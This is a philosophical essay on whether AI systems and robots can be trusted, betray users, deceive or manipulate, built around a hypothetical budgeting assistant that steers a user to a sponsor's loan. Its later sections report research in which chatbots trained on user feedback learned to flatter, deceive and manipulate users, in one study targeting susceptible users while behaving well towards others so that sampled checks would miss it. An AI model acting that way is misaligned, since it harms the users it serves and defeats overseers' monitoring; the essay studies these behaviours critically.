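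The third requirement seems to favour the restricted concept, because it is hard to see how a vacuum cleaner could betray anyone. Viehoff replies that trust between people often fails without anything as strong as betrayal. When a student he trusted to attend an online office hour doesn't turn up, he is only slightly annoyed. He suggests that such cases, like betrayal, involve an unexpected reversal, and that a machine can surprise us in this way too. But this criterion is too weak, because a sudden hailstorm is also an unexpected reversal, and nobody has a complaint against the hail. Maria does have a complaint against her flatmate Izzy for forgetting dinner, even if she half expected it.

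Viehoff's more interesting argument concerns actual people, who use the word "trust" inconsistently. Ryan and another critic, Al, fear that if people call machines trustworthy, they will keep making assumptions about them that only make sense for other people. A user might believe that an assistant cares about her and overlook the company's responsibility. Viehoff doubts that this confusion is common. He cites work by Malle and Ullman suggesting that people who assess AI in terms of trust are no more likely than others to hold it fully responsible.

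He also argues that restricting the concept has a drawback. If we can't trust a machine, we can't distrust it either, and can only decide not to rely on it. People often have little choice about using technology from large companies whose aims differ from their own. They may need a way to express suspicion and resentment, and "I don't rely on it" is too weak for someone who has to use it anyway. Trust might also improve the technology, much as the shopkeeper's trust might help her new cashier become honest. By treating a system as something that should deserve trust, users tell its designers what standard they expect.

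The obvious reply is that users can distrust the company. Directing their anger at the assistant may even protect the company. But Ana may not know whether to blame the app's operator, the developer of the underlying model or the lender for what she sees on her screen. "I don't trust this thing" might be all she can say. Viehoff reaches no firm conclusion, because the answer depends partly on how people would actually use the words.

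He has some sympathy for Philip Nickel's compromise. On Nickel's account, a doctor trusts a diagnostic system if she gives it discretion over something she values and expects it to serve its purpose. Her trust is in the system itself, but its designer is to blame if it fails. Viehoff objects that if she feels betrayed by the designer, she must have trusted the designer too.

What someone trusts and who can breach that trust seem to be separate questions. Suppose a guide dog leads a blind man into traffic because its training school skipped half of the lessons to save money. It is natural to say both that the man trusted the dog and that the school let him down. Nickel separates these questions for machines, and he holds that only the makers can commit the breach.

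### Relations and networks

In *Can We Trust Robots?* (2012), Mark Coeckelbergh criticises many of these arguments for assuming that separate individuals inspect one another and then decide whether to trust. He thinks people in relationships usually already have some trust in each other, and only later ask whether it is justified. A robot that people live and talk with may come to seem like a "quasi-other", something between a person and a tool. He thinks they can then have a kind of quasi-trust in it, even though it doesn't meet the usual criteria for being trusted.

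Ryan calls this misplaced trust. He accepts that people can say they trust a robot, but thinks that doing so may mislead them about what it is and make it easier for companies to avoid responsibility. Coeckelbergh is probably right about how such trust arises, since few people draw up a list of requirements before they start talking to a machine in their kitchen. But, as with the couples who agreed to keep things casual, the fact that an attachment has formed doesn't tell us what either side owes the other. On an account based on appearances, a robot can certainly seem to breach its owner's trust. We need some further argument to show that it has really wronged her or that somebody else has. (John Danaher's ethical behaviourism, on which a robot's behaviour can be enough to give it moral status, would be one.)

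Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani extend Walker's idea of default trust to networks that include people and software. Someone who bids in an eBay auction depends on the seller, the support staff, the developers and the code, mostly without thinking about any of them. Buechner and Tavani argue that she can trust the whole network, including its artificial members. They also discuss Walker's example of an airline passenger who gets poor service and resents the airline without resenting any particular employee.

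Ryan replies that the bidder trusts eBay and perhaps the people who work there. She expects them to deal with fraud and run the auction fairly, but she only relies on the website to work. He argues that the network's software doesn't become something she can trust, however complicated the network becomes.

Buechner and Tavani describe the bidder's attitude better, since she probably couldn't say how much of her confidence is in the company and how much is in the code. But Ryan is more convincing about who is accountable. The passenger can resent the airline because it sold her a ticket and can apologise or refund it. If responsibility is spread evenly across a network of people and programs, each participant can blame the others, and someone who has lost money may find that no single participant has wronged her. On Buechner and Tavani's view, software could take part in a breach of trust,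 but only as a member of such a network.

### Obligations that come from a function

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp try to explain how a machine could be trustworthy without goodwill, understanding or blame. They argue that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come with its function. A heart is supposed to pump blood, and is a bad heart if it doesn't, even though it has no desires. In the same sense, a system for detecting tumours is supposed to detect them. This also helps explain why people want AI to be safe, fair and explainable, since a system often needs these qualities to do its job properly.

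The idea fits well with Simion and Willard-Kyle's argument that we are entitled by default to trust someone to do something if a norm in force requires him to do it. We don't need evidence in his favour unless something counts against trusting him. If functions generate norms for machines, a similar entitlement might cover a user who takes an assistant's advice on her first day using it.

The function is hard to identify. If the designers' intentions determine it, an assistant designed to steer Ana to the sponsor's loan fulfills its function when it steers her there. It would be trustworthy as a salesman for the lender, but that would be of little use to Ana.

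Simion and Kelp also allow for functions that come from a thing's history. Animals have hearts because hearts pumped blood in their ancestors, so pumping blood is the heart's function even though nobody designed it. Perhaps Ana's assistant is still around because it helped people manage their money. Helping them would then be its function, and steering them would be a failure. But it may also be around because sponsors pay for it, and then its history supports both functions. One could instead take the assistant's function to be what the company tells users it is for. That seems right in Ana's case, but the answer then depends mostly on the company's commitment to her.

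On this account, a machine can fail to meet its own obligations, so it can be untrustworthy in its own right. That does not settle whether it can also wrong anyone. A heart that stops has failed to do what it was supposed to do, but it has not wronged its owner. The debate continues, and in 2025 Kelp and Simion published replies to commentators on trustworthy AI.

### Trusting the makers

A third position is that trust in a machine is really trust in the people who made it. According to Nguyen, Sanford Goldberg holds that when someone feels betrayed by her iPhone, her complaint is against the company behind it. This explains how people can have strong feelings about an object without supposing that the object owes them anything. It also attributes the breach to people who can be held responsible for it.

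Nguyen has two objections. First, developers do not fully understand or control some of the systems that people trust, including those built by machine learning, so trust in the system goes beyond anything its makers can vouch for. Second, trust in an object and trust in its makers raise different questions. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know what has happened to it since it left the factory, not whether the manufacturer meant well. A person can also trust a phone and despise the company that made it.

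These are good objections to the claim that trust in a machine is just trust in its makers, but weaker ones to the claim that only the makers can breach it. If the rope snaps because its owner left it in the sun for ten summers, nobody has breached her trust. But the manufacturer has if it knowingly sold her a rope from a bad batch, even if she never thought about the manufacturer. Incomplete understanding isn't an excuse either. A company that offers financial advice through a system it can't fully predict has chosen to do so, and it can at least test the system, say what it can't guarantee, and withdraw the system if it goes wrong.

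Some people will doubt that a company is any more capable of being trusted than a machine. Ryan mentions two possible answers. A company might have commitments of its own, or trust in it might be a complicated form of trust in the people who work there. Either would explain why Ana can complain to the company about a promise in its advertising.

### Friends and services

In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that the word "trust" causes much of the trouble because it covers two different things. Interpersonal trust, the kind we have in friends, concerns their character and intentions. Social trust is our confidence that strangers and institutions will behave reliably, whatever their intentions, and it rests mainly on laws and security technology. You can ask a friend to take a package across town, or you can pay the post office to do it without needing to know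 the postal workers.

Schneier thinks social trust often works better than personal trust, and it allows millions of strangers to deal with one another. The food in a fast-food restaurant staffed by teenagers is probably safer than the food in an expensive one, because the company's procedures leave little to chance. His other example is Uber, which monitors both driver and passenger and has them rate each other, so neither needs to know anything about the other's character.

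The danger comes when people mistake a service for a friend. Companies already encourage this with mascots and chatty social media accounts. Schneier expects AI to make it much worse, because chatbots talk like people and we tend to assume that a thing is the same inside as it appears. An assistant that someone consults all day will also learn more about her than a search engine does. He calls such systems "double agents", because they seem to work for the user while secretly working for the company. If a chatbot recommends a hotel, the user can't tell whether it is the best deal or the hotel paid a commission. He stresses that companies choose to make assistants seem human and could design them to be more obviously services.

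Schneier offers these predictions more as warnings than as findings. His distinction also needs some adjustment. He describes social trust as no more than reliability and predictability, which Baier would call reliance. But an assistant that always favours the highest-paying lender is perfectly predictable to anyone who knows how it works. It is a double agent because it claims to be on the user's side, and that claim matters only if the user was entitled to more than predictability.

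Schneier's own remedy seems to recognise this. He wants the law to treat companies that handle people's data through AI much as it treats doctors, lawyers and accountants, who, as fiduciaries, have a legal duty to act in their clients' best interests. A fiduciary has the kind of commitment that Hawley's account requires. A service can therefore owe people loyalty without being their friend, provided that someone has undertaken that duty or the law has imposed it.

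On the question of breach, he argues that some human is always responsible for what an AI does, though he allows that this may change. He objects to laws that regulate AI systems instead of the people and companies that control them.

A company that gives its assistant a warm voice because people confide in warm voices encourages users to trust the assistant as they would a friend. Ryan's phrase "misplaced trust" can sound as if the user alone is to blame for this mistake, but the company set out to cause it. Like a confidence trickster, the company can't use that mistake as an excuse, so it can't avoid its obligations by pointing out that the assistant is only software.

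### Assistants that talk, remember and act

Most of these arguments began with technology simpler than today's assistants. A rope can't tell a climber that it will hold her, but Ana's assistant can write, "I'll only ever suggest loans that are right for you." If Ryan is right, this sentence doesn't commit the assistant to anything, because the assistant can't be held responsible for it. But the company put the assistant there to speak to its customers. A shop that hangs up a sign offering refunds can't refuse one on the grounds that signs don't make promises. Likewise, it seems the company can't disown an assurance that it wrote or could easily have foreseen. What the company owes is less clear if a user spends an hour coaxing the assistant into a promise that nobody would have expected.

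An assistant's memory mainly affects the user. If it remembers her rent, her debts and last month's argument with her landlord, it can give better advice, so she has more reason to stop checking it. On Nguyen's account her trust deepens, but on Hawley's nothing changes unless the company has also made further commitments, for instance by inviting her to confide in the assistant.

An assistant that acts for the user has something closer to the discretion that Baier thought central to trust. Suppose Ana tells it to keep her out of overdraft and lets it decide how. Tavani excused Johnny-Bot because its code allowed it only one course of action. That excuse is harder to apply to a trained system, where no line of code determines which loan it will choose for her. But the assistant isn't necessarily responsible for its choice. A guide dog can surprise its trainer, yet it wouldn't make sense to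 blame the dog. Showing that an assistant can itself breach trust would require showing that it can understand what Ana has asked of it and answer to her for the result.

Delegation also changes how a company can fail Ana. If the assistant signs her up for the sponsor's loan overnight, the company has breached her trust, much as an agent does when he sells a client's house to his own cousin at a low price. The assistant hasn't played on her fears or hurried her into a decision, because she didn't make one. Any manipulation probably came earlier, when the app persuaded her to let the assistant borrow on her behalf.

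## Can a robot or chatbot betray its user?

Ryan holds that AI can disappoint its users but can't betray them. Danaher argues in *Robot Betrayal* that some robots can betray them. In his view, a robot can become something like its user's friend, and it betrays her if it then hides what it is really doing. The argument depends on what it means for a robot to deceive someone and whether a robot's affection can be genuine.

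### When does a robot deceive?

Philosophers usually define deception partly by what the deceiver believes and intends. This definition is hard to apply to robots, because some people think robots deceive us precisely by seeming to have beliefs and intentions. Danaher therefore starts from an account by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who look at the norms of conversation.

They say every conversation has standing norms, which are shared expectations about its purpose and how people should take part. The main one is usually to tell the truth, but sometimes another matters more. If a friend shows you his poem and you say he must have put a lot of work into it, you are avoiding saying whether it is good, but friends expect that sort of thing.

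On Bridewell and Isaac's account, a speaker deceives when she violates the standing norms to serve some ulterior end. Her words need not be false. She might distract someone with an irrelevant truth, or flatter him without caring whether the flattery is accurate. In an interview with Gizmodo, Bridewell imagines a saleswoman who says that a car's high mileage means it will last a long time. She is mistaken if she believes this, but lying if she knows better and wants the sale. In *Reasoning About Deceit*, he and Isaac add that we should respond differently to the two cases, since a false belief may call for education and a lie for a formal challenge.

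Isaac and Bridewell think robots should sometimes deceive people. Isaac told Gizmodo that if a murderer demands to know where his intended victim is, a robot that can lie could send him the wrong way, while an honest one could only stay silent. He would also like robots to compliment people on their haircuts, because small insincerities help people get along. (Users might feel differently if the robot's manufacturer also sold shampoo.)

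Danaher extends this account to cover a robot's appearance and gestures as well as its speech. He also allows the ulterior end to be somebody else's. On his definition, a robot deceives someone when:

1. it uses a signal, such as a statement or a humanlike gesture;
2. it uses the signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally have of such signals, most often because it is false or misleading; and
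3. this serves an ulterior end, which may belong to the robot or to a third party such as its manufacturer.

The third condition doesn't require the robot to have a mind. Danaher says even a simple algorithm has a goal in the sense that it works towards some output. He defines robots as having bodies, but none of the three conditions requires one, and he uses Siri to illustrate the kind of conversation he has in mind. So the definition also fits Ana's budgeting assistant. When the assistant miscalculates her repayments, it tells her something false but doesn't deceive her, because the error serves no further end. It does deceive her when it covertly steers her to the sponsor's loan, probably even in the version where nobody asked for the steering, since training gave the system a goal, in Danaher's modest sense, of getting users to accept offers.

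### Three things a robot can deceive people about

Danaher classifies deceptive signals by their subject.

- External state deception is about the world outside the robot. For example, a diagnostic robot might exaggerate a patient's illness to tempt him into treatment he doesn't need.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or feeling that it actually lacks. A robot might tell you it missed you when it can't miss anyone.
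- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or state that the robot does have. Danaher takes his main example from *Averting Robot Eyes*, by Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues (2017). A robot turns its eyes away from someone, as a polite person would, while a concealed camera goes on recording her.

He doesn't think external state deception raises any special problem. If it is wrong for a doctor to exaggerate a patient's illness, it is also wrong for a robot to do so.

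Critics often treat false displays of feeling and hidden cameras as a single problem, "dishonest anthropomorphism", which means using humanlike features to mislead people about a machine. Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger worry about it because people respond to such features automatically. Someone who sees a robot's eyes expects it to see roughly what a person would, and may not suspect that it can also see in infrared.

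Danaher thinks it is a mistake to group concealment with simulation. The robot that looks away may have eyes that really can see, so it isn't faking an ability. Another robot may seem to gaze at its owner but have no vision, so it isn't hiding anything. He also thinks concealment is morally serious, whereas simulated affection usually isn't deception at all.

One message can belong to more than one category. If Ana's assistant says the sponsor's loan suits her best, it both misleads her about the loan and conceals its instruction to favour the sponsor. The concealment seems worse for her in the long run, because she could discover that the loan was bad and, not knowing about the instruction, still ask the assistant about the next one.

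### Is simulated affection deceptive?

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". She argues that a robot that cries or expresses concern tricks people into thinking the relationship is mutual. Bridewell does not object to such robots but partly agrees with her. He told Gizmodo that since nobody knows whether robots can have emotions, it is safe to call a robot deceptive if it signals humanlike emotions.

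Danaher replies with a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. When we decide how to treat a robot, he says, its outward behaviour is the best evidence of what it feels, and no other evidence overrides it. If a robot consistently acts as though it cares about you, you are entitled to believe that it does, at least for ethical purposes. Danaher is making a claim about evidence, and doesn't say that caring about someone consists of behaving in a certain way.

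His main argument is that behavior is all we have to go on with other people. His partner can't look inside his mind to check that he loves her, so she has to judge by what he says and does. He sees no reason to require more evidence from a robot.

She also knows that he is made of the same stuff as she is, but Danaher doesn't think this should outweigh behaviour. If a robot whimpered as consistently as a dog does, he thinks only an unjustified loyalty to biology would lead us to take the dog seriously and ignore the robot. He doesn't think brains settle the matter either. Some people have much less brain tissue than usual because of fluid in the skull, yet they behave much like everyone else, and nobody doubts that they have feelings. If such a person turned out to have no brain tissue at all, Danaher thinks it would be hard to say why we should start doubting it. He adds that when we are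 unsure whether we have duties to something, it is better to include too much than too little.

People can still be wrong about robots. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, but you might find out by checking whether its gaze follows you around the room or whether it can describe your clothes. Similarly, a robot that expresses affection but often acts against its owner's interests may be a false friend. On Danaher's view, this is because its behaviour is inconsistent, not because it lacks some inner feeling.

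Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel defend humanlike robots differently. They think emotional signals help people and robots coordinate, and that people can respond to these signals without believing anything false. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* calls much the same reaction "partial deception". People who know that something is a machine may still begin to care about it or hesitate to hurt it, often without noticing its effect on them.

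Danaher is right that we judge other people's feelings by their behaviour, but the same behaviour can be better evidence in one case than in another. Smoke is good evidence of fire unless someone has switched on a smoke machine. Years of affectionate words from a partner are good evidence of love partly because few people would keep them up for any other reason. A company might train a chatbot to produce the same words because they keep customers subscribing. This doesn't prove that the chatbot feels nothing, but it makes the words weaker evidence than they would be from a person. Requiring consistent behaviour doesn't help much, because the company can train for consistency as well. (People have also bred dogs to be appealing, but not to say whatever will sell a subscription.)

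The argument from caution has a similar problem. If we can't tell whether a robot has feelings, that is a good reason not to kick it, but not a good reason to tell it your secrets. When the user is the one at risk, the safer mistake is to assume that the robot is not her friend.

Danaher also treats evidence from inside the machine somewhat unevenly. He has to let us open the robot to look for a camera, yet he doesn't think anything we find inside could override its displays of affection. He could reply that everyone can recognize a camera, but nobody knows what the absence of feeling looks like. That seems fair, but it is a better reason to be unsure about the robot's affection than to believe in it.

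### From deception to betrayal

Danaher takes his account of betrayal from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thin relations from thick ones. A typical thin relation is a market exchange, in which the parties owe each other little beyond what they have agreed. Thick relations are ties such as family and friendship. Margalit says a "glue" of shared belonging, history and meaning holds them together. People in a thick relation owe each other loyalty. They have to protect one another's interests and trust one another not to work against those interests.

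Margalit argues that betrayal breaks down a thick relation by giving someone good reason to reconsider what it meant. A man who learns that his wife has had a lover for ten years may see the holidays they took in those years differently. Margalit and Stout both think betrayal typically involves a third party. Danaher adds that one of the most common ways to betray someone is to convince her that the relation is thick while secretly acting against it, which is a form of hidden state deception.

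He gives two main reasons for thinking that people can have thick relations with robots. Companies sell some robots as companions, friends or carers, and he thinks these companies shouldn't be able to escape the duties that go with those roles by pointing out that the product is a robot. He also thinks that anything that produces the glue can produce a thick relation. A robot that shares moments with its owner, laughs with her and helps her out can become part of her life story. But he expects people's relations with some robots, such as self-driving cars and robot baristas, to stay thin.

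In a thin relation, the user's protection comes mostly from her contract, and other moral considerations can easily outweigh it. A thick relation involves a duty of loyalty that is harder to override. So a companion robot that looks away but keeps filming does something worse than a shop's hidden camera, even if both record the same amount. A manufacturer might claim that the robot's thick relation is with the company, so it may deceive users on the company's behalf. Danaher finds this implausible because the robot has shared its experiences with the user, and the company is an outsider.

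The argument needs ethical behaviourism because, on Danaher's view, if a companion robot's affection is fake, there is no thick relation to betray, and the hidden camera is just one more form of spying. He notes the irony that people like Turkle, who think all such relations are fake, can't easily explain why spying by a companion is especially bad.

But perhaps a robot or chatbot can betray its user. Suppose a spy moves in with a political activist and reports on her for three years without ever caring about her. Although the relationship was fake from the start, she could rightly say that he betrayed her. Because he encouraged her to treat him as a partner, he owed her what a partner owes, just as the confidence trickster owed it to his victim to take proper care of her savings. Turkle could likewise say that a company betrays its customers if it sells them a robot as a friend and films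 them.

Danaher might reply that the spy was capable of loyalty, whereas a robot without feelings isn't. That would be a good reason to deny that the robot is the betrayer, but the company could still be one. Of his two reasons for thinking the relation is thick, the point about marketing seems to place the duty of loyalty on the company, while the point about shared experience seems to place it on the robot. He doesn't explain what holding a robot to a duty would involve. Its owner could demand an apology and would no doubt get a good one, but it is unclear what that would be worth.

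Margalit suggests at one point that thick relations are uniquely human, though he doesn't discuss robots. Danaher guesses that Margalit would say robots lack the necessary capacities, and replies that robots' behaviour can be enough to show that they have them. This reply doesn't address the worry that the history behind a thick relation has to be shared. A woman may remember the winter she was ill and her robot read to her every night, but the robot may lose its memory of that winter in the next software update. When people with amnesia forget their marriages, we don't conclude that the marriages were never real, but the robot's case differs because a company can choose to delete its memories, for example to save on storage.

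Another objection is that people don't expect loyalty from robots. Studies by Bertram Malle and colleagues suggest that people want robots to pay more attention to consequences than humans do, and a robot that did so might give up its owner's secrets for the greater good. Danaher replies that these studies were about dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several, not companion robots. He adds that what people expect of robots doesn't settle what they ought to expect.

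He mentions an alternative that doesn't require friendship. Robots in roles like a lawyer's or a company director's, or the people who make and control them, could have a fiduciary duty like the one Schneier wants for companies that handle people's data through AI. He thinks this could work well in some cases, but that the law would have to extend such duties well beyond the few professions they now cover. He also thinks relying on these duties alone would overlook the benefits of welcoming robots into thick relations.

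A fiduciary duty would suit Ana because she wants honest advice about money. It would be strange to say that she and her budgeting app share a sense of belonging. Even for companion robots, extending a legal duty to the makers may be easier than showing that the robot really cares.

### Deception that nobody intended

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that deception depends on what the deceived person believes, not on what anyone intended, so a robot deceives people if it leads them to believe that it loves or understands them. Moths that blend into tree bark, for example, deceive birds without intending to. Some care homes give people with dementia dolls that the manufacturers meant only as toys for children. Many of these people come to believe that the doll is a real baby, and some have offered it their own bed so that it could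 sleep well.

Tom Sorell and Heather Draper define deception as intentionally creating false beliefs, so they don't think that Paro, a furry robot seal used to comfort older people, deceives anyone. It can comfort people without anyone trying to make them believe it is a real seal.

The Sharkeys judge whether a deception is wrong by its likely effects, whatever the intentions behind it. They don't object to all illusions. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares such technology to stage magic, and the Sharkeys agree that an audience that knows something about robots can enjoy the trick. They are more worried about young children and people with dementia. A child whose robot always agrees with him may not learn the give and take of friendship. An old woman's family may visit less because she seems to have company. She may also confide in the robot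 without realising who else will hear what she says. The Sharkeys admit that some of these risks are speculative, since it would be unethical to leave children with robots for years to see what happened.

They also worry that people will overestimate what robots understand. A robot minding a child might not be able to tell whether he has picked up the scissors for a craft project or to poke them into the toaster.

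The Sharkeys and Danaher both drop the requirement that a deceiver have a conscious intention, but Danaher still requires an ulterior end. They also disagree about simulated affection. The Sharkeys say that robots are not sentient and won't be for the foreseeable future, so anyone who thinks her robot loves her is mistaken. Danaher would ask how they know this. The Sharkeys offer little argument for their claim, but their practical worries don't depend on it, since a company can sell an old woman's secrets whether or not her robot has feelings for her.

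The resident who mistakes a doll for a baby is deceived in the Sharkeys' sense, but it doesn't follow that anyone has betrayed her. A breach of trust also requires someone who has taken on a responsibility and failed in it. The Sharkeys deny that this could be the robot, but they think developers and sellers are partly responsible for harmful deceptions they should have foreseen. They mention marketing that described a toy robot called Cozmo as having "real emotions". A company that carelessly fails to foresee such harm may breach its customers' trust, but it hasn't deliberately manipulated them.

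The Sharkeys find it hard to see how to prevent harmful deceptions. They doubt that a robot's repeated reminders that it is only a machine would stop people from getting attached to it. They think it would be better to make companies show that robots for the care of children or vulnerable older people are safe before selling them, as drug companies do with drugs. The law could also stop robots that pose as friends from using people's data to influence what they buy.

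### How people judge the three kinds of deception

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) tested Danaher's categories on 498 people from an online research platform. Each participant read one of three short stories.

- External state: a robot carer tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, that her husband will be home soon. He died about three years ago.
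- Hidden state: a robot housekeeper in a holiday rental films while it cleans, including when Alex, a guest, is in the house. Alex doesn't know about the filming.
- Superficial state: a robot in a home goods store is helping Anita carry a couch and says it will be really sore tomorrow. It can't feel anything, but Anita is concerned, tells it to stop and asks another worker to help instead.

Participants rated their approval from −100 to 100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also said whether the behaviour was deceptive, with "not sure" as an option.

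| | Lie to Maria | Hidden filming | Claim of soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Average deceptiveness | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Called it deceptive | 93 of 169 | 117 of 161 | 92 of 166 |

People rated the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the claim of soreness, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the claim. This fits Isaac and Bridewell's view that some deceptions serve a good enough end. When Rosero and colleagues asked how people would justify the robot's behaviour, 98 of those who read about Maria said it spared her feelings or prevented harm, and only ten said nothing could justify it. For the hidden filming, 38 suggested security or a check on the cleaning, while 58 said it was unjustifiable. A press article, Brewer Gillham's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024), reports that most participants thought the filming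 was unjustifiable, but the 58 who said so were only about a third of the group.

Only 36 of 166 people said the robot's complaint in the couch story was not deceptive. Rosero and colleagues had expected this story to produce more "not sure" answers than the others, because philosophers disagree about such cases, but it didn't. The result is only weak evidence against Danaher, because readers of the story are told that the robot has no feelings, and his argument is about what to believe when nobody can tell us that.

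The researchers also asked whether anyone else in the story was deceptive. Of those who read about the filming, 111 named the owner or manager of the property and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. Only about a fifth thought nobody else was involved, compared with roughly three-quarters for each of the other stories. According to the paper's abstract, people traced the hidden deception to the designers. However, far more of them named the owner or manager. They seem to have looked for someone who would want the film.

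The study has important limits. As Rosero and colleagues acknowledge, each kind of deception appeared in only one story, and the stories differed in other ways. People may have preferred the lie to Maria because it was kind rather than because it was about the outside world. The participants spent about five minutes reading and answering questions, and were not deceived themselves. When asked which behaviour they had been rating, only about 60% of those who read about the filming explicitly mentioned it.

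The study also did not test whether friendship makes concealment worse. Alex has just arrived at the house and has no history with the robot, so on Danaher's account their relationship is weak. People still disapproved of the filming more than of anything else, which suggests that they object to secret recording even when there is no friendship to betray. To test Danaher's claim, researchers would have to compare reactions to the same camera in a robot that a family had lived with for years and in one they had rented for the weekend. A chatbot version could use a companion that someone confides in every night and an assistant she uses once to compare loans, with both secretly instructed to promote the same lender.

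## Whose deliberate act is it when a machine manipulates?

Danaher's definition requires a robot's deceptive signal to serve an ulterior end, but that end may be someone else's, such as the manufacturer's. The arrangement resembles the one in Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano secretly writes for him. When the company instructs the assistant to play on Ana's fear of missing the rent, the assistant is in Christian's position, delivering a message that serves the company's plan.

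In variant 4, the developers rewarded accepted offers, and training produced an assistant that steers frightened people towards loans. Deliberate manipulation would require an intention to influence people through their fear. There is no Cyrano here, the developers had no such intention, and it is doubtful whether the assistant has intentions at all. So perhaps nobody deliberately manipulated Ana, or perhaps manipulation doesn't require the kind of intention that philosophers usually have in mind.

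### How a system learns to manipulate

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe two main ways a language model could come to manipulate people. It may imitate manipulation in its training data, since manipulation is common in novels and internet arguments. It may also learn to manipulate because manipulation earns reward. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train chatbots to produce answers that human raters approve of, and raters can approve of a wrong answer because it sounds right. Carroll and colleagues mention the suggestion that chatbots sound authoritative even when they are wrong because an authoritative tone fooled their raters.

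Researchers say a system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward the system receives in training. They can study incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which has one kind of node for the system's decisions, another for facts about the world and a third for the reward. In Ana's case, one arrow would run from the assistant's message to her level of fear, another from her fear to her decision about the loan, and a third from that decision to the reward. Because a path from the message to the reward passes through her fear, the assistant has what researchers call an instrumental control incentive over her fear. If frightened users were no more likely to accept offers than calm ones, the second arrow would disappear and so would the incentive.

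A system may have an incentive without acting on it, for example because its training was too short or included too few frightened users. Whether it has the incentive also depends on the period over which developers add up its reward. An assistant rewarded over a whole year could gain from making Ana anxious in March so that she borrows in June, while one rewarded within a single conversation would gain nothing from it.

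Experiments suggest that systems do act on such incentives. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy and help with bookings. The chatbots learned to win good ratings by manipulating and deceiving the users. When only a small minority of users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well towards everyone else. Sampling conversations could therefore miss the problem, because most of the sample would look fine. However, the users were simulated, and the experiments optimised for their feedback much more directly than a careful company would.

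Batu El and James Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) comes closer to Ana's case. They trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. As the models became more persuasive, they generally became more likely to misrepresent products or spread disinformation, despite instructions to stay truthful.

The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off,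 but OpenAI released it because the standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

Sycophancy isn't always manipulation, since polite friends flatter each other too. A chatbot that makes an angry user angrier does fit Noggle's picture of moving someone's emotions away from where they should be. Noggle's manipulator, though, intends to move them there, and OpenAI says that it did not. (That is the company's account of its own motives, but it had little to gain from a model that embarrassed it within a week.)

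### Only the makers manipulate

One response is that people who say an algorithm manipulated them are speaking loosely, and mean that its builders did. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a blog post about its authors' paper "Manipulative Machines", finds this response reasonable but limited.

In the post's hypothetical example, an engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users, measuring interest by how long people watch and how often they click. After some training, the algorithm shows American users extreme right-wing videos calling for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise with the videos. Others find them repulsive but can't look away, and some of these may buy a gun because the videos have frightened them. The engineer expected only that people would see things they were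 already interested in, yet something may seem to have manipulated the frightened viewers.

If only makers can manipulate, then nobody manipulated these viewers. That conclusion isn't absurd, because a badly designed product can seriously harm people without anyone manipulating them, and they can still hold its designers responsible. On this view, the developers in variant 4 were at worst negligent, like engineers who fit a car with weak brakes.

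But unlike the failed brakes, Ana's assistant does what it was built to do. The developers wanted users to accept offers, and its warnings about the rent get them to accept. A closer comparison is with a manager who pays her sales staff entirely by commission and never asks how they sell. If a salesman frightens a customer into buying, he has manipulated the customer deliberately and the manager has encouraged it. In Ana's case, the developers are in the manager's position, but software has replaced the salesman, so no one meant to frighten her.

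Baron's standard of recklessness partly fills the gap. Developers would be reckless if they had read about experiments like those of Williams and colleagues and still rewarded only acceptances, but not if they had no reason to expect the effect.

### Manipulation without an intention

Cardiff University's post drops the requirement of intention. It starts from the idea that someone or something manipulates people if it influences them by bypassing their rational decision-making. This is too broad, as the post shows with the case of Daniel, who has been sober for three months and has recently left a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and a desire to get drunk overwhelms him. The stranger hasn't manipulated Daniel, even though seeing the stranger's face bypassed his reasoning.

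The post therefore adds a second condition, that a manipulative feature must be there partly because it tends to influence people in this way. The stranger's face would look the same whatever effect it had on Daniel. But the Instagram algorithm shows extremist videos partly because people watch more of them than they would rationally choose to. So the algorithm manipulates its viewers even though nobody intended it to.

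By this standard, Ana's assistant manipulates her in variant 4, because it warns her about the rent partly because of how such warnings affected users during training. The account also casts some doubt on whether the assistant's miscalculation of her repayments in variant 1 is innocent. If the error makes loans look cheaper than they are, users would accept more offers, and training that rewarded acceptances might preserve the error. It would look like an honest mistake to Ana, and perhaps to the developers, even though it had the same origin as the warnings.

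One could object that the account applies to many things besides software. A cuckoo chick's begging calls get a smaller bird to feed it, and cuckoos presumably have such calls because they work. If the smaller bird had rational capacities to bypass, the chick would seem to be manipulating it. Biologists sometimes talk this way, so defenders of the account might accept the result, though nobody blames the chick. Saying that a machine manipulates in this sense describes how it influences people and why it came to do so, but doesn't show that the machine has wronged anyone or could be held responsible for what it did.

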